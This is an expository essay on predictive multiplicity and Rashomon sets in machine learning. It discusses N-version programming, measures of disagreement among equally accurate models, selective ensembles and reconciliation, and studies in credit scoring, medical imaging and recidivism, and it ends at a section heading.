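In a 2023 white paper, the UK government defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, that it thought called for a special regulatory response. The paper applies "adaptivity" to systems trained "once or continually", so the word covers more than change after release. The government was concerned that such systems work from patterns people often cannot discern, and that they can develop abilities their programmers did not foresee. The first concern is opacity, and the second is closer to undetermined behaviour, although the paper's definition does not mention that a training procedure could have returned a different model. Autonomy, which means acting without a person's express intent or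 continuing control, raises the separate question of who is responsible.

The National Academies make the best case for treating change as fundamental. They describe cars and many other machines as operating in "open worlds", where new kinds of objects keep appearing. A safe system has to notice a new kind of vehicle, and its makers then have to collect examples and retrain it. On this account, a learned system that never changes becomes less safe over time, so its makers must keep replacing the model.

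Change after release can be controlled. A maker can freeze each version and submit it for approval, and some regulators approve a plan of future changes in advance. Such change also cannot fully explain why learned systems are hard to certify, because Delseny and colleagues and Vidot and colleagues both consider only systems that finish learning before they enter service and still find serious obstacles to certifying them.

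In the notation $f = A(D, s)$, new data change $D$, so $f$ will usually change even if the seed makes no difference, and the problem would remain in the imaginary case. Underspecification makes it worse. If neither the old data nor the new determine how the detector treats cyclists at dusk, retraining on images of a new delivery robot could alter that behaviour. Retraining can shift every parameter at once, whereas a developer who patches ordinary software can analyse which functions the patch affects.

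### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

All these accounts compare learned systems with conventional software, as does the view that undetermined behaviour is what matters. That view assumes that conventional development leaves much less behaviour undetermined. Yet two programmers given the same specification will write different programs, and an experiment from the 1980s measured how differently such programs behave.

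In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The method should give high reliability if the versions fail independently, because two versions would then seldom fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

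Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, who were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

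Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of such cases, given their individual failure rates, would have been about 126. The expected number on which three or more failed would have been less than one, but there were 704. On two of those, eight programs failed.

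Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can be arranged in either of two ways. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped them to correct.

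Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment covered a single application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs so easy to write that people are once more producing many versions from one specification, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code.

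The experiment shows that a written specification and a passed test do not determine a program's behaviour either. Among programs that passed all 200 of their test cases, failures in the million cases ranged from zero to 9,656. But the parallel with learned models is incomplete, because these programs differed in ordinary accuracy and the short test was too weak to show it. The worst program had roughly a one in seven chance of passing 200 cases. A longer test of the same kind separates such programs, whereas models from an underspecified training procedure can score equally well on the held-out test however long it is.

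The National Academies suggest having several teams independently write the requirements for a learned system and treating good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson found are a reason to give such agreement less weight. Programmers who never spoke to each other brought the same misconceptions to the task, much as separately trained networks bring the same inductive bias.

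When the 27 programs disagreed, the specification determined which of them were wrong. Knight and Leveson could then find each fault in the code, say what the programmer had misunderstood and correct it. If two pedestrian detectors disagree about a photograph, a person can usually tell which is right by looking at it. But that resolves the disagreement only for that photograph, and the developers still have no faulty line of code to correct and no written rule for working out where else the detector will go wrong.

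## The case that having many good models is an advantage

If training could return many equally accurate models, some may behave badly in use, but others may behave well. A builder who knows this can look for a good one. On this view, the range of possible models that D'Amour and colleagues describe as a weakness of training procedures is also an advantage.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the case with credit records that the American scoring company FICO released for a competition. The task was to use 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether they would default on a loan. The organisers thought that no model could be both accurate and easy to understand. Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model. Their average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and each figure varied by about two percentage points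 between test samples. A two-layer model that people can read scored highest. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%.

The models reached similar scores by relying on different inputs. Scrambling the data on how much of their credit limit borrowers had used raised the loss of logistic regression, a standard model, by 23%, but did not change the loss of the two-layer model.

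Suppose a regulator wants a bank's model never to predict lower risk as the number of missed payments rises. Such a model is monotone in missed payments. If a monotone model comes within half a percentage point of the best model's accuracy, the bank can adopt it and lose at most that much. The bank can then no longer claim that accuracy requires a non-monotone model. A certifier could demand simplicity, or smaller differences between demographic groups, on the same grounds.

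According to *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022), US lending law already contains a version of this argument. Under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not use a practice that falls disproportionately on a protected group if a less harmful alternative would meet its business need equally well. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity would be such an alternative, so a lender that doesn't adopt it runs a legal risk. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes that firms in housing, employment and credit have a duty to search for such models.

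The argument requires at least one good model to have the desired property, and having many good models does not guarantee this. When the property is simplicity, Rudin and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect it. The Rashomon set consists of all models in a given class whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. If $k$ balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least $k$ accurate simple models. The same reasoning applies to monotonicity or fairness only if models with those properties are also spread throughout the class.

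Rudin and colleagues make their claim mainly for tabular data with noisy outcomes. Nobody can predict with certainty who will default on a loan, so beyond a certain point extra complexity only lets a model fit chance patterns, and it predicts no better than a simple one. They acknowledge that certain kinds of neural network have a clear advantage on images and text, and that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated rule determines every answer exactly. A runway detector works on images that people can label almost exactly, so its certifier has much less reason than a bank regulator to expect a simple model to do as well.

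### Searching the set for a better model

The most direct way to use a set of good models is to list them and keep those that meet the extra requirement. Algorithms can now make such a list for some simple kinds of model, usually in minutes. TreeFARMS, for example, listed the 1,365 best small decision trees for a dataset on reoffending. Rudin and colleagues find that experts are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they see, because they notice flaws in it. With the full list, they can choose another model without more training. If no model on the list meets the requirement, they know that no good model of that kind does. Builders of large neural networks can't get a full list, so they can only train many models and check each one.

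Black, Raghavan and Barocas recommend that developers write down the extra requirements, with reasons, before choosing a model. Their example lending model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have near-equal true positive rates across demographic groups. They advise stating the desired behaviour itself, because deleting a forbidden input such as race may leave the predictions unchanged. They also want developers to record the time and money available for the search, so that an auditor can judge whether it was thorough. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the new question as "which accurate model should we choose?"

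However, a bank that chooses from many models may pick one that was only lucky on the test set. Suppose that 100 models each wrongly reject 10% of the reliable borrowers in a minority group, and the test set contains 50 such borrowers. Each model has about a 3% chance of rejecting at most one of them. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one model did this, and the bank would pick it as unusually fair. In practice the errors overlap, which lowers the figure, but the bank still needs new cases to evaluate the model it has chosen. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, also warns that selection among trained models can overfit. The danger is smaller for properties that an inspector can verify from the model itself, such as whether a tree has seven endpoints, because checking them doesn't require a sample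 of borrowers.

### Acting only where the models agree

A builder can also keep several good models and combine their answers by averaging or majority vote. Averaging could not settle the epidemic forecast, but it does make a system less dependent on the seed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) tried to reduce this dependence in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They compared 24 neural networks that differed only in their seeds. At least two of the networks disagreed on 57% of the test cases in a small German credit dataset, and on between 4% and 10% in each of six other datasets.

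A vote removes much of this inconsistency, but another batch of networks could reverse a close result. Black, Leino and Fredrikson therefore let the system abstain:

1. Train $n$ networks with different random seeds.
2. For each case, count the votes for the two most popular answers.
3. Calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven.
4. If that probability is 5% or less, return the winning answer. Otherwise abstain, and refer the case to a person if one is available.

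For any given case, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning an answer other than the one the training procedure gives most often across seeds. With five networks, the system always abstains, because a fair coin gives a unanimous result in $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$ of sets of five tosses, which is above the 5% limit. With ten networks, a vote of nine to one is enough (2.1%), but eight to two is not (10.9%).

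Black, Leino and Fredrikson built systems of ten networks each. When two of these systems both made a prediction for a test case, the predictions always matched. The systems abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and on 3% to 6% of the cases in the other datasets.

Models can agree and still be wrong, though. In a small example, three models assess the same 100 loan applicants, and each gets 10 wrong. The bank acts on the models' prediction when all three agree and refers the other applicants to a loan officer. Its coverage is the share of applicants on whom it acts.

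| | Mostly separate errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 81 | 88 |
| All three models wrong | 4 | 9 |
| Models disagree, so the bank refers the case | 15 | 3 |
| Coverage | 85% | 97% |
| Error where the bank acts | 4 of 85 (4.7%) | 9 of 97 (9.3%) |

In the first column, abstention halves the error rate but requires 15 referrals. In the second, it barely lowers the error rate, even though the models agree more often. A bank that looked only at the rate of agreement would prefer the second group of models.

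Both patterns occur in Black, Leino and Fredrikson's results. Their published figures imply that with twenty networks, the system answered 84% of the German credit cases and was right on about 80% of those, compared with 75% for a plain vote on every case. On dosing data for warfarin, a blood thinner, it answered 97% of cases and was right on only 69% of them, almost exactly the accuracy of a plain vote. Nearly all the remaining errors were shared by most of the networks.

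### An attempt to certify single predictions

If every good model gives the same answer for a case, an inspector might vouch for that answer. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment*, built a certificate on this principle and found that it was a worse guide to errors than a single model's confidence.

The predictions concern developing cells. Biologists measure which genes are active in each cell, and software infers an order of development and each cell's probability of becoming each mature type. The results depend on settings the analyst chooses, such as the number of genes to include. Usually nobody can observe what a measured cell would have become, so there is no test error to define a Rashomon set. Bhupatiraju instead held back some genes, ordered the cells using the others, and measured how smoothly the activity of the held-back genes changed along that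 order. Bhupatiraju excluded a setting from the set only if it did worse than a baseline by clearly more than the variation between random seeds.

For cell $i$ and setting $\theta$, the margin $m_i(\theta)$ is the probability of the fate that the baseline model chose minus the probability of its strongest rival. The certificate uses the smallest margin in the set $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\text{certified margin}_i = \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{R}} m_i(\theta).$$

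If this is above zero, every model in the set assigns the cell to the same fate.

Bhupatiraju simulated 75 datasets of 300 cells each, with known fates. The study compared ways of ranking cells by reliability on the 28 datasets that contained a real fork and passed its other checks. The score below is the probability that a wrongly assigned cell ranks as less reliable than a correctly assigned one, so guessing would give 0.5.

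| Measure of reliability | Score |
|---|---|
| Smallest margin in the set (the certificate) | 0.682 |
| Variation of the baseline's margin between seeds | 0.854 |
| Margin of the single baseline model | 0.965 |
| Median margin in the set | 0.973 |

The median's small lead over the baseline could easily be chance. Bhupatiraju attributes the certificate's failure to its use of the minimum, which depends entirely on whichever model disagrees most. The certificate scored 0.933 when the set held four reruns that differed only in seed, and 0.701 when it held four models with different settings. An earlier version of the study reported better results because a bug had left only the seed reruns in the set. Agreement among near-copies means little, so a certifier would want a varied set, but variety made the certificate uninformative.

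Bhupatiraju expects the same failure wherever someone takes the worst case over a varied set of models. That seems right, though the effect may differ in size. The admission test scored only the order of the cells, so it could admit a setting that predicted their fates badly. A set defined by prediction error would exclude more such models.

The certificate was somewhat informative. In the simulations, the baseline's assignment was wrong for 28.5% of uncertified cells and 4.9% of certified ones. Bhupatiraju also used real blood cells with inherited genetic barcodes, which show what a cell's relatives became. For these cells, the predictions conflicted with the observed fate in 27.7% of uncertified cases and 11.3% of certified ones. Agreement can therefore help decide which cases to refer to a person, although the single model's margin, which takes much less computation, ranked the simulated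 cells better.

The study also includes a case of a shared flaw. Some of the simulated datasets had no fork, so there were no separate fates to predict. The software still divided the cells into two fates, in much the same way under every setting. The method certified about 97% of these cells, compared with 55% to 59% where a fork existed. In one comparison on the real blood cells, certified predictions were wrong more often than uncertified ones, 45.3% against 26.6%.

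### Using a disagreement to improve both models

When two models disagree about many people, past outcomes can show that at least one of them is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this into a procedure for models that predict probabilities.

Suppose that models 1 and 2 predict the chance of default, and that model 1's prediction is much higher than model 2's for a fifth of all borrowers. Within that group, model 1 predicts an average risk of 30% and model 2 predicts 10%, while 12% of the group actually defaulted. Because the two averages are 20 percentage points apart, at least one would have been off by 10 points or more whatever the actual default rate. Model 1's average is 18 points too high, so the procedure subtracts 18 points from each of its predictions in the group.

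This correction always reduces the squared error. If $\Delta$ is the observed average minus the model's average in the group, so that $\mathbb{E}[f - y] = -\Delta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f + \Delta - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] + 2\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f-y] + \Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] - \Delta^2.$$

In the example, the error within the group falls by $0.18^2 = 0.0324$, and the error over all borrowers falls by a fifth of that. The procedure then looks for another large group on which the models disagree, and repeats. Every round removes at least a minimum amount of error, and error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end, and when it does the two models agree about almost everyone. For the few people on whom they still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest using a panel of experts or giving each person the more favourable prediction.

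They conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one can be improved. They attribute predictive multiplicity, in which good models make conflicting predictions for the same case, to builders confining themselves to one class of models. The corrected model may fall outside that class, so a bank that chose a model because it was simple or monotone could lose that property by reconciling it with another.

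*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested the reconciliation procedure 4,517 times on five datasets about people. The procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for thousands, and it nearly always removed all the disagreement between models. With more than two models, the builder has to reconcile them one after another, and the order affects the result. On one income dataset, two orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146. Plain averaging sometimes gave a lower error than reconciliation.

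Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day may be describing real chance or missing a pattern that fixes each day's weather in advance, and we cannot tell which from outcomes alone. The corrections also need recorded outcomes for the group in dispute, which limits their use for safety. If two tree-naming models disagree about leafless oaks and all the photographs come from summer, there is nothing to correct them against. Reconciliation can therefore remove disagreement only within the training distribution.

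### The same model everywhere

Voting and reconciliation make a system's answers more consistent, which can do harm if every organisation ends up with the same answers. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of reliable borrowers. If they all use the same model, a tenth of reliable borrowers cannot get a loan from any of them. If they use ten models with independent errors, each lender makes just as many mistakes, but all ten reject only about one reliable borrower in ten billion.

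Black, Raghavan and Barocas see another benefit in having many good models, since lenders who train their models separately will tend to make different mistakes. They also note that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took such differences as a sign that many credit scores were arbitrary, based on a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. A rejected applicant could fairly ask why the lender used this model and not an equally accurate one that would have approved the loan, but the same differences between models give that applicant a chance with another lender.

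Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest that each private lender or employer could draw its own model at random from those that meet its written requirements. They prefer the majority vote for a government, which has a special duty to treat people consistently. They recognise that private firms may still converge by buying from the same vendor. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers who follow the same conventions, such as using a popular architecture without checking that it suits the task, tend to produce models that behave alike.

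Even separately chosen models may fail the same people. Jain and Creel (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, study cases with more qualified candidates than places, using healthcare as their example. Many allocations would do equally well overall, but the good models may not reflect that variety. Jain and Creel give three reasons: methods for sampling good models are limited, decision-makers usually pick the people with the lowest predicted risk, and structural biases can lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky.

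A manufacturer that installs one frozen model in every car concentrates errors in the same way. If that model fails to detect wheelchair users at dusk, every car in the fleet will fail to detect them. Installing several models would spread the errors only if the models failed on different people, and the manufacturer would have to certify each model.

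## How many good models there are, and how often they disagree

A company that could build many equally good models needs to know how often they disagree. The choice between them matters little if they give almost everyone the same answer, but if they often disagree, a loan decision or a diagnosis can depend on the random seed used in training.

The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) says Breiman was concerned with explanation. If several models predict equally well but explain the outcome differently, inspecting one of them cannot show which explanation is right. Marx and colleagues studied the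 predictions instead, because many models are now built only to predict, and their predictions can affect who gets a loan or parole.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues start from a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Write $\hat R(f)$ for the share of $n$ known cases that model $f$ gets wrong, and $f_0$ for the most accurate model in the class, which serves as the baseline. The Rashomon set with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

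$$\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat R(f) \le \hat R(f_0) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

If the baseline errs on 30% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 31%. A tolerance above zero makes sense because a model that does slightly worse on these cases may do better in use.

Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one model in the set would decide differently from the baseline:

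$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{S}_\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if a single model from the set replaced the baseline:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in \mathcal{S}_\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)].$$

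The formulas differ only in where the maximum appears. Ambiguity counts every case whose prediction changes under at least one of the models, while discrepancy counts only the changes made by the single model that changes the most, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cases, each with two inputs that are either 0 or 1. The right answer is yes when exactly one input is 1.

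| Inputs | Cases | Right answer | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| (0, 1) | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 25 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 25 | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

Bold marks wrong answers. No linear classifier can get all four rows right, so the lowest possible error rate is 25%, and all four models belong to the set even with a tolerance of zero. Each model fails on a different row, so any two disagree on exactly two rows, or 50 cases, and discrepancy is 50%. Model d differs from the baseline, model a, in the first row, c in the second and b in the third, and all three differ from it in the fourth. Ambiguity is therefore 100%, which means that every answer depends on which of the four best models the developer picked.

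Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If $B$ is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

$$\text{share on which } f \text{ and } f_0 \text{ disagree} = \hat R(f) + \hat R(f_0) - 2B.$$

$B$ cannot be negative, and $\hat R(f)$ is at most $\hat R(f_0) + \varepsilon$ for any model in the set, so

$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2\hat R(f_0) + \varepsilon.$$

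In the example, this gives $2 \times 25\% + 0 = 50\%$, which the four models reach because no two of them share an error.

Accuracy does not limit ambiguity in the same way. Suppose 100 models are tested on the same 100 cases, and each gets a different one wrong. Any two models disagree on only two cases, yet ambiguity is 100%. A manufacturer that replaces one of these models with another can promise that 98% of the answers will stay the same, but it cannot say which 98% until it has chosen the replacement.

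### Finding the good models

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity on real data by predicting whether people would be arrested again. One of their datasets, with 5,380 records, comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess risk. They searched the linear classifiers with integer programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with whole-number variables by ruling out large groups of solutions at a time.

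To measure discrepancy, the program searches for the classifier that disagrees with the baseline on the most people while keeping its error within the tolerance. To measure ambiguity, it searches separately for each person, looking for the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction from the baseline's. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, the person's prediction is ambiguous. If the program runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds on the answer.

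The best linear classifier erred on 32.7% of the training cases and 33.4% of the test cases. Marx and colleagues report that, on the training cases, a model only 1% less accurate would change over 17% of the predictions, and that the choice of model affects the predictions of 44% of people. They also report that one such model changed 15.1% of the predictions on the test cases. The general bound would have allowed a discrepancy of about 66%, so the two models must make mostly the same errors.

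The same two models illustrate Breiman's point about explanation. The baseline gives almost no weight to whether the charge was a misdemeanour, while the competing model gives it about as much weight as being 46 or older.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets that Marx and colleagues studied. It also differed between groups. In the violent crime data, model choice affected 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

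Exact searches are also possible for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that with only ten yes-or-no inputs and up to four questions in a row, the Rashomon set alone can contain more than a trillion trees. The paper's algorithm, SORTeD, lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point and know that no better tree is missing.

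SORTeD scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each endpoint, and lower scores are better. The first question splits the cases into two groups, and the tree's score is the sum of the scores of its two branches. Suppose the two best left branches score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right branches score 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree combines the two branches that score 0.10, for a total of 0.20. The next best tree changes only one side, so its score is either $0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42$ or $0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50$. SORTeD lists the tree that scores 0.42 and saves the other for later. It applies the same rule within each branch and computes branches only as they are needed. This makes it up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, the earlier algorithm for listing trees.

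SORTeD can still take many hours when there are hundreds of inputs. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster algorithm, PRAXIS, which doesn't guarantee a complete list of good trees. For each possible question, PRAXIS quickly builds one good tree below it, and drops the question if that tree's score is outside the tolerance. It can miss a tree if the quick method does badly on a branch where a careful search would have done well. On one dataset with 472 yes-or-no inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD nearly 35 hours. Where the complete set was known, PRAXIS found more than 98% of it on average. The ambiguity calculated from a PRAXIS list is a lower limit, since a missing tree might be the only one that changes somebody's prediction, but it is probably close to the true figure.

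For large neural networks, researchers can only retrain with different seeds and keep the networks that score well. If these networks belong to the Rashomon set, the disagreement among them is a lower bound on the disagreement in the whole set, and may be far below it. Marx and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on the COMPAS data by fitting 1,100 linear models with different settings of a standard method. They found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the exact search. They conclude that such a sample can detect multiplicity but cannot certify that there is none.

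The disagreement researchers measure may not be a lower bound on the multiplicity, because they usually set the tolerance relative to the best network they trained. If a much better one exists, some of their networks don't belong to the true Rashomon set, and the disagreement among them may overstate the multiplicity.

Retraining gives better evidence about the training procedure, which may never return most of the Rashomon set. A car maker that wants to know what next month's retraining might change should study a sample of the models its own procedure returns. A loan applicant who wants to know whether any equally accurate model would have approved the loan needs a search of the full Rashomon set.

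### When models predict probabilities

Two models can give everyone the same yes-or-no answer and still disagree about the risk. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two such models with almost equal losses (0.41 and 0.42). For one case, the first predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. Both are below the 50% threshold, so counting the answers that differ would show no conflict. But a doctor might well treat a patient with a 40% risk of serious illness differently from one with a 9% risk.

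Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest probability that any model in the set gives to a case, which they call its viable prediction range:

$$V_\varepsilon(x) = \Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{S}_\varepsilon} f(x),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{S}_\varepsilon} f(x)\Big].$$

To estimate the top of the range for one patient, researchers refit the model while requiring that the patient's predicted risk be at least, say, 30%. If the refitted model's performance stays within the tolerance, 30% is a viable prediction, and they try a higher figure. To estimate the bottom, they set an upper limit on the predicted risk instead and try lower figures.

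Ambiguity and discrepancy can also be applied to predicted probabilities once the user decides how large a difference counts as a conflict. The condition $|f(x_i) - f_0(x_i)| \ge \delta$ replaces $f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)$ in both formulas, where $\delta$ might be 5 percentage points in one application and 30 in another. In experiments with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found more conflict for unusual cases near the decision boundary, for minority groups, and for data in which the two outcomes are hard to separate.

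When there are more than two possible answers, Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon proposed in 2022, summarises the spread in one number. Let $f(x)$ now stand for the whole list of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. The capacity for case $x$ is

$$2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{w}\ \inf_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{f \sim w}\big[D(f(x)\,\|\,q)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a single compromise forecast, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weights $w$ determine how much each model counts. The formula uses the weights that put the models as far as possible from even the best compromise. If every model gives the same probabilities, the capacity is 1. If there are $k$ possible answers and each has a model that is certain of it, the capacity is $k$.

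With two possible answers, the scale therefore runs from 1 to 2. The forecasts of 9.3% and 40.0% alone give a capacity of only about 1.07, although the gap between them could change a patient's treatment. A doctor would learn more from the viable prediction range.

### Recent measurements

The highest figures for medical images come from small datasets. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied blood cells, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans and OCT scans. They took networks already trained on everyday photographs, gave each a new last layer with random parameters, and trained the whole network on the medical images. For each kind of image and each of four architectures, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the seed for that last layer.

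Lockfisch and colleagues counted a network as equally good if the confidence interval for its error rate overlapped with that of the best network, rather than fixing a tolerance in advance. All but two of the 1,000 networks met this criterion. The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one architecture to 50% for breast ultrasounds with another.

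The test for equal quality was lenient where data were scarce. The breast ultrasound test set had only 156 scans. With one architecture, the best network got 9.6% of them wrong, and a network with a 20% error rate would still have counted as equally good. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from networks that are worse.

Lockfisch and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which compares two networks image by image. For one architecture on the abdominal scans, the test could not distinguish 67% of the other networks from the first one trained. When the comparison was with the best network instead, that share fell to 12%. The 12% is probably too low, because choosing the best network on the test images favours one that did well on them by chance.

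More accurate networks disagreed less. On breast ultrasounds and OCT scans, a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the share of unanimous diagnoses by 12.8 and 9.9 points, respectively. On the other three kinds of image, it changed both very little. One would expect this if errors leave room for disagreement.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report more agreement among good models than earlier work on recidivism had suggested. They studied prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built new scoring rules that add up points for 43 facts about a prisoner, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. They also required that no rule raise a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation, and that each rule's error rates be similar across groups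 defined by age, sex and nationality.

Singh and Castillo collected 78 rules within one percentage point of the best. The rules gave quite different weights to the same facts, yet two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of people on average. All 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo calculated the lowest possible agreement for a given error rate. If $r$ of $K$ models misjudge a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that each err on 35% of people, roughly the test error of their basic scoring rule, the minimum agreement is about 54%. The actual rules agreed far more often because they tended to misjudge the same people.

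Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements may have excluded the models most likely to disagree. Their search method could also explain part of the result, because they looked for fair models and then counted disagreements, whereas Marx and colleagues searched for a conflicting model for each person. The 30% of people on whom the 78 rules disagreed is therefore a lower bound. It is less than the 44% from the exact COMPAS search but three times the 10% from the sample of refitted models.

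In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the randomness in training causes disagreement. They trained groups of 100 networks in which only one thing varied: the initial parameters, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In a fourth group, all three varied.

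When Apicella and colleagues trained networks on three tabular datasets, varying the initial parameters usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed most. Varying the data order or dropout left more networks within the tolerance, and they disagreed less often. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how often they disagree. Varying the initial parameters made less difference on the two image datasets, but the architecture was also different there, so the cause could be the network or the data.

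These results also suggest that the medical study may understate disagreement, because its networks all started from the same parameters except in the last layer and saw the images in the same order.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Apicella and colleagues found an ambiguity of up to about 50%. The networks misclassified about 14% of the photographs, so two average networks could disagree on at most about 28%. Ambiguity was higher because different networks disagreed with the rest on different photographs.

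The table below compares the studies. Some count a case as ambiguous if any two models disagree about it, without naming a baseline. This gives the same result, because if two models disagree, at least one must differ from the baseline.

| Study | Data | Models | Tolerance | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues, 2020 | COMPAS re-arrests | All linear classifiers | 1 percentage point | 44% |
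| Marx and colleagues, 2020 | COMPAS re-arrests | Sample of 1,100 linear models | 1 percentage point | 10% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues, July 2025 | Five kinds of medical image | 50 networks for each kind and architecture | Overlapping confidence intervals | 1.2% to 50% |
| Singh and Castillo, June 2026 | Releases from Catalan prisons | 78 scoring rules | 1 percentage point | About 30% |
| Apicella and colleagues, September 2026 | CIFAR-10 photographs | Groups of 100 networks | Up to 3 percentage points | Up to about 50% |
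| Apicella and colleagues, September 2026 | Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | Groups of 100 networks | Up to 3 percentage points | Usually below 20% |

### What the answer depends on

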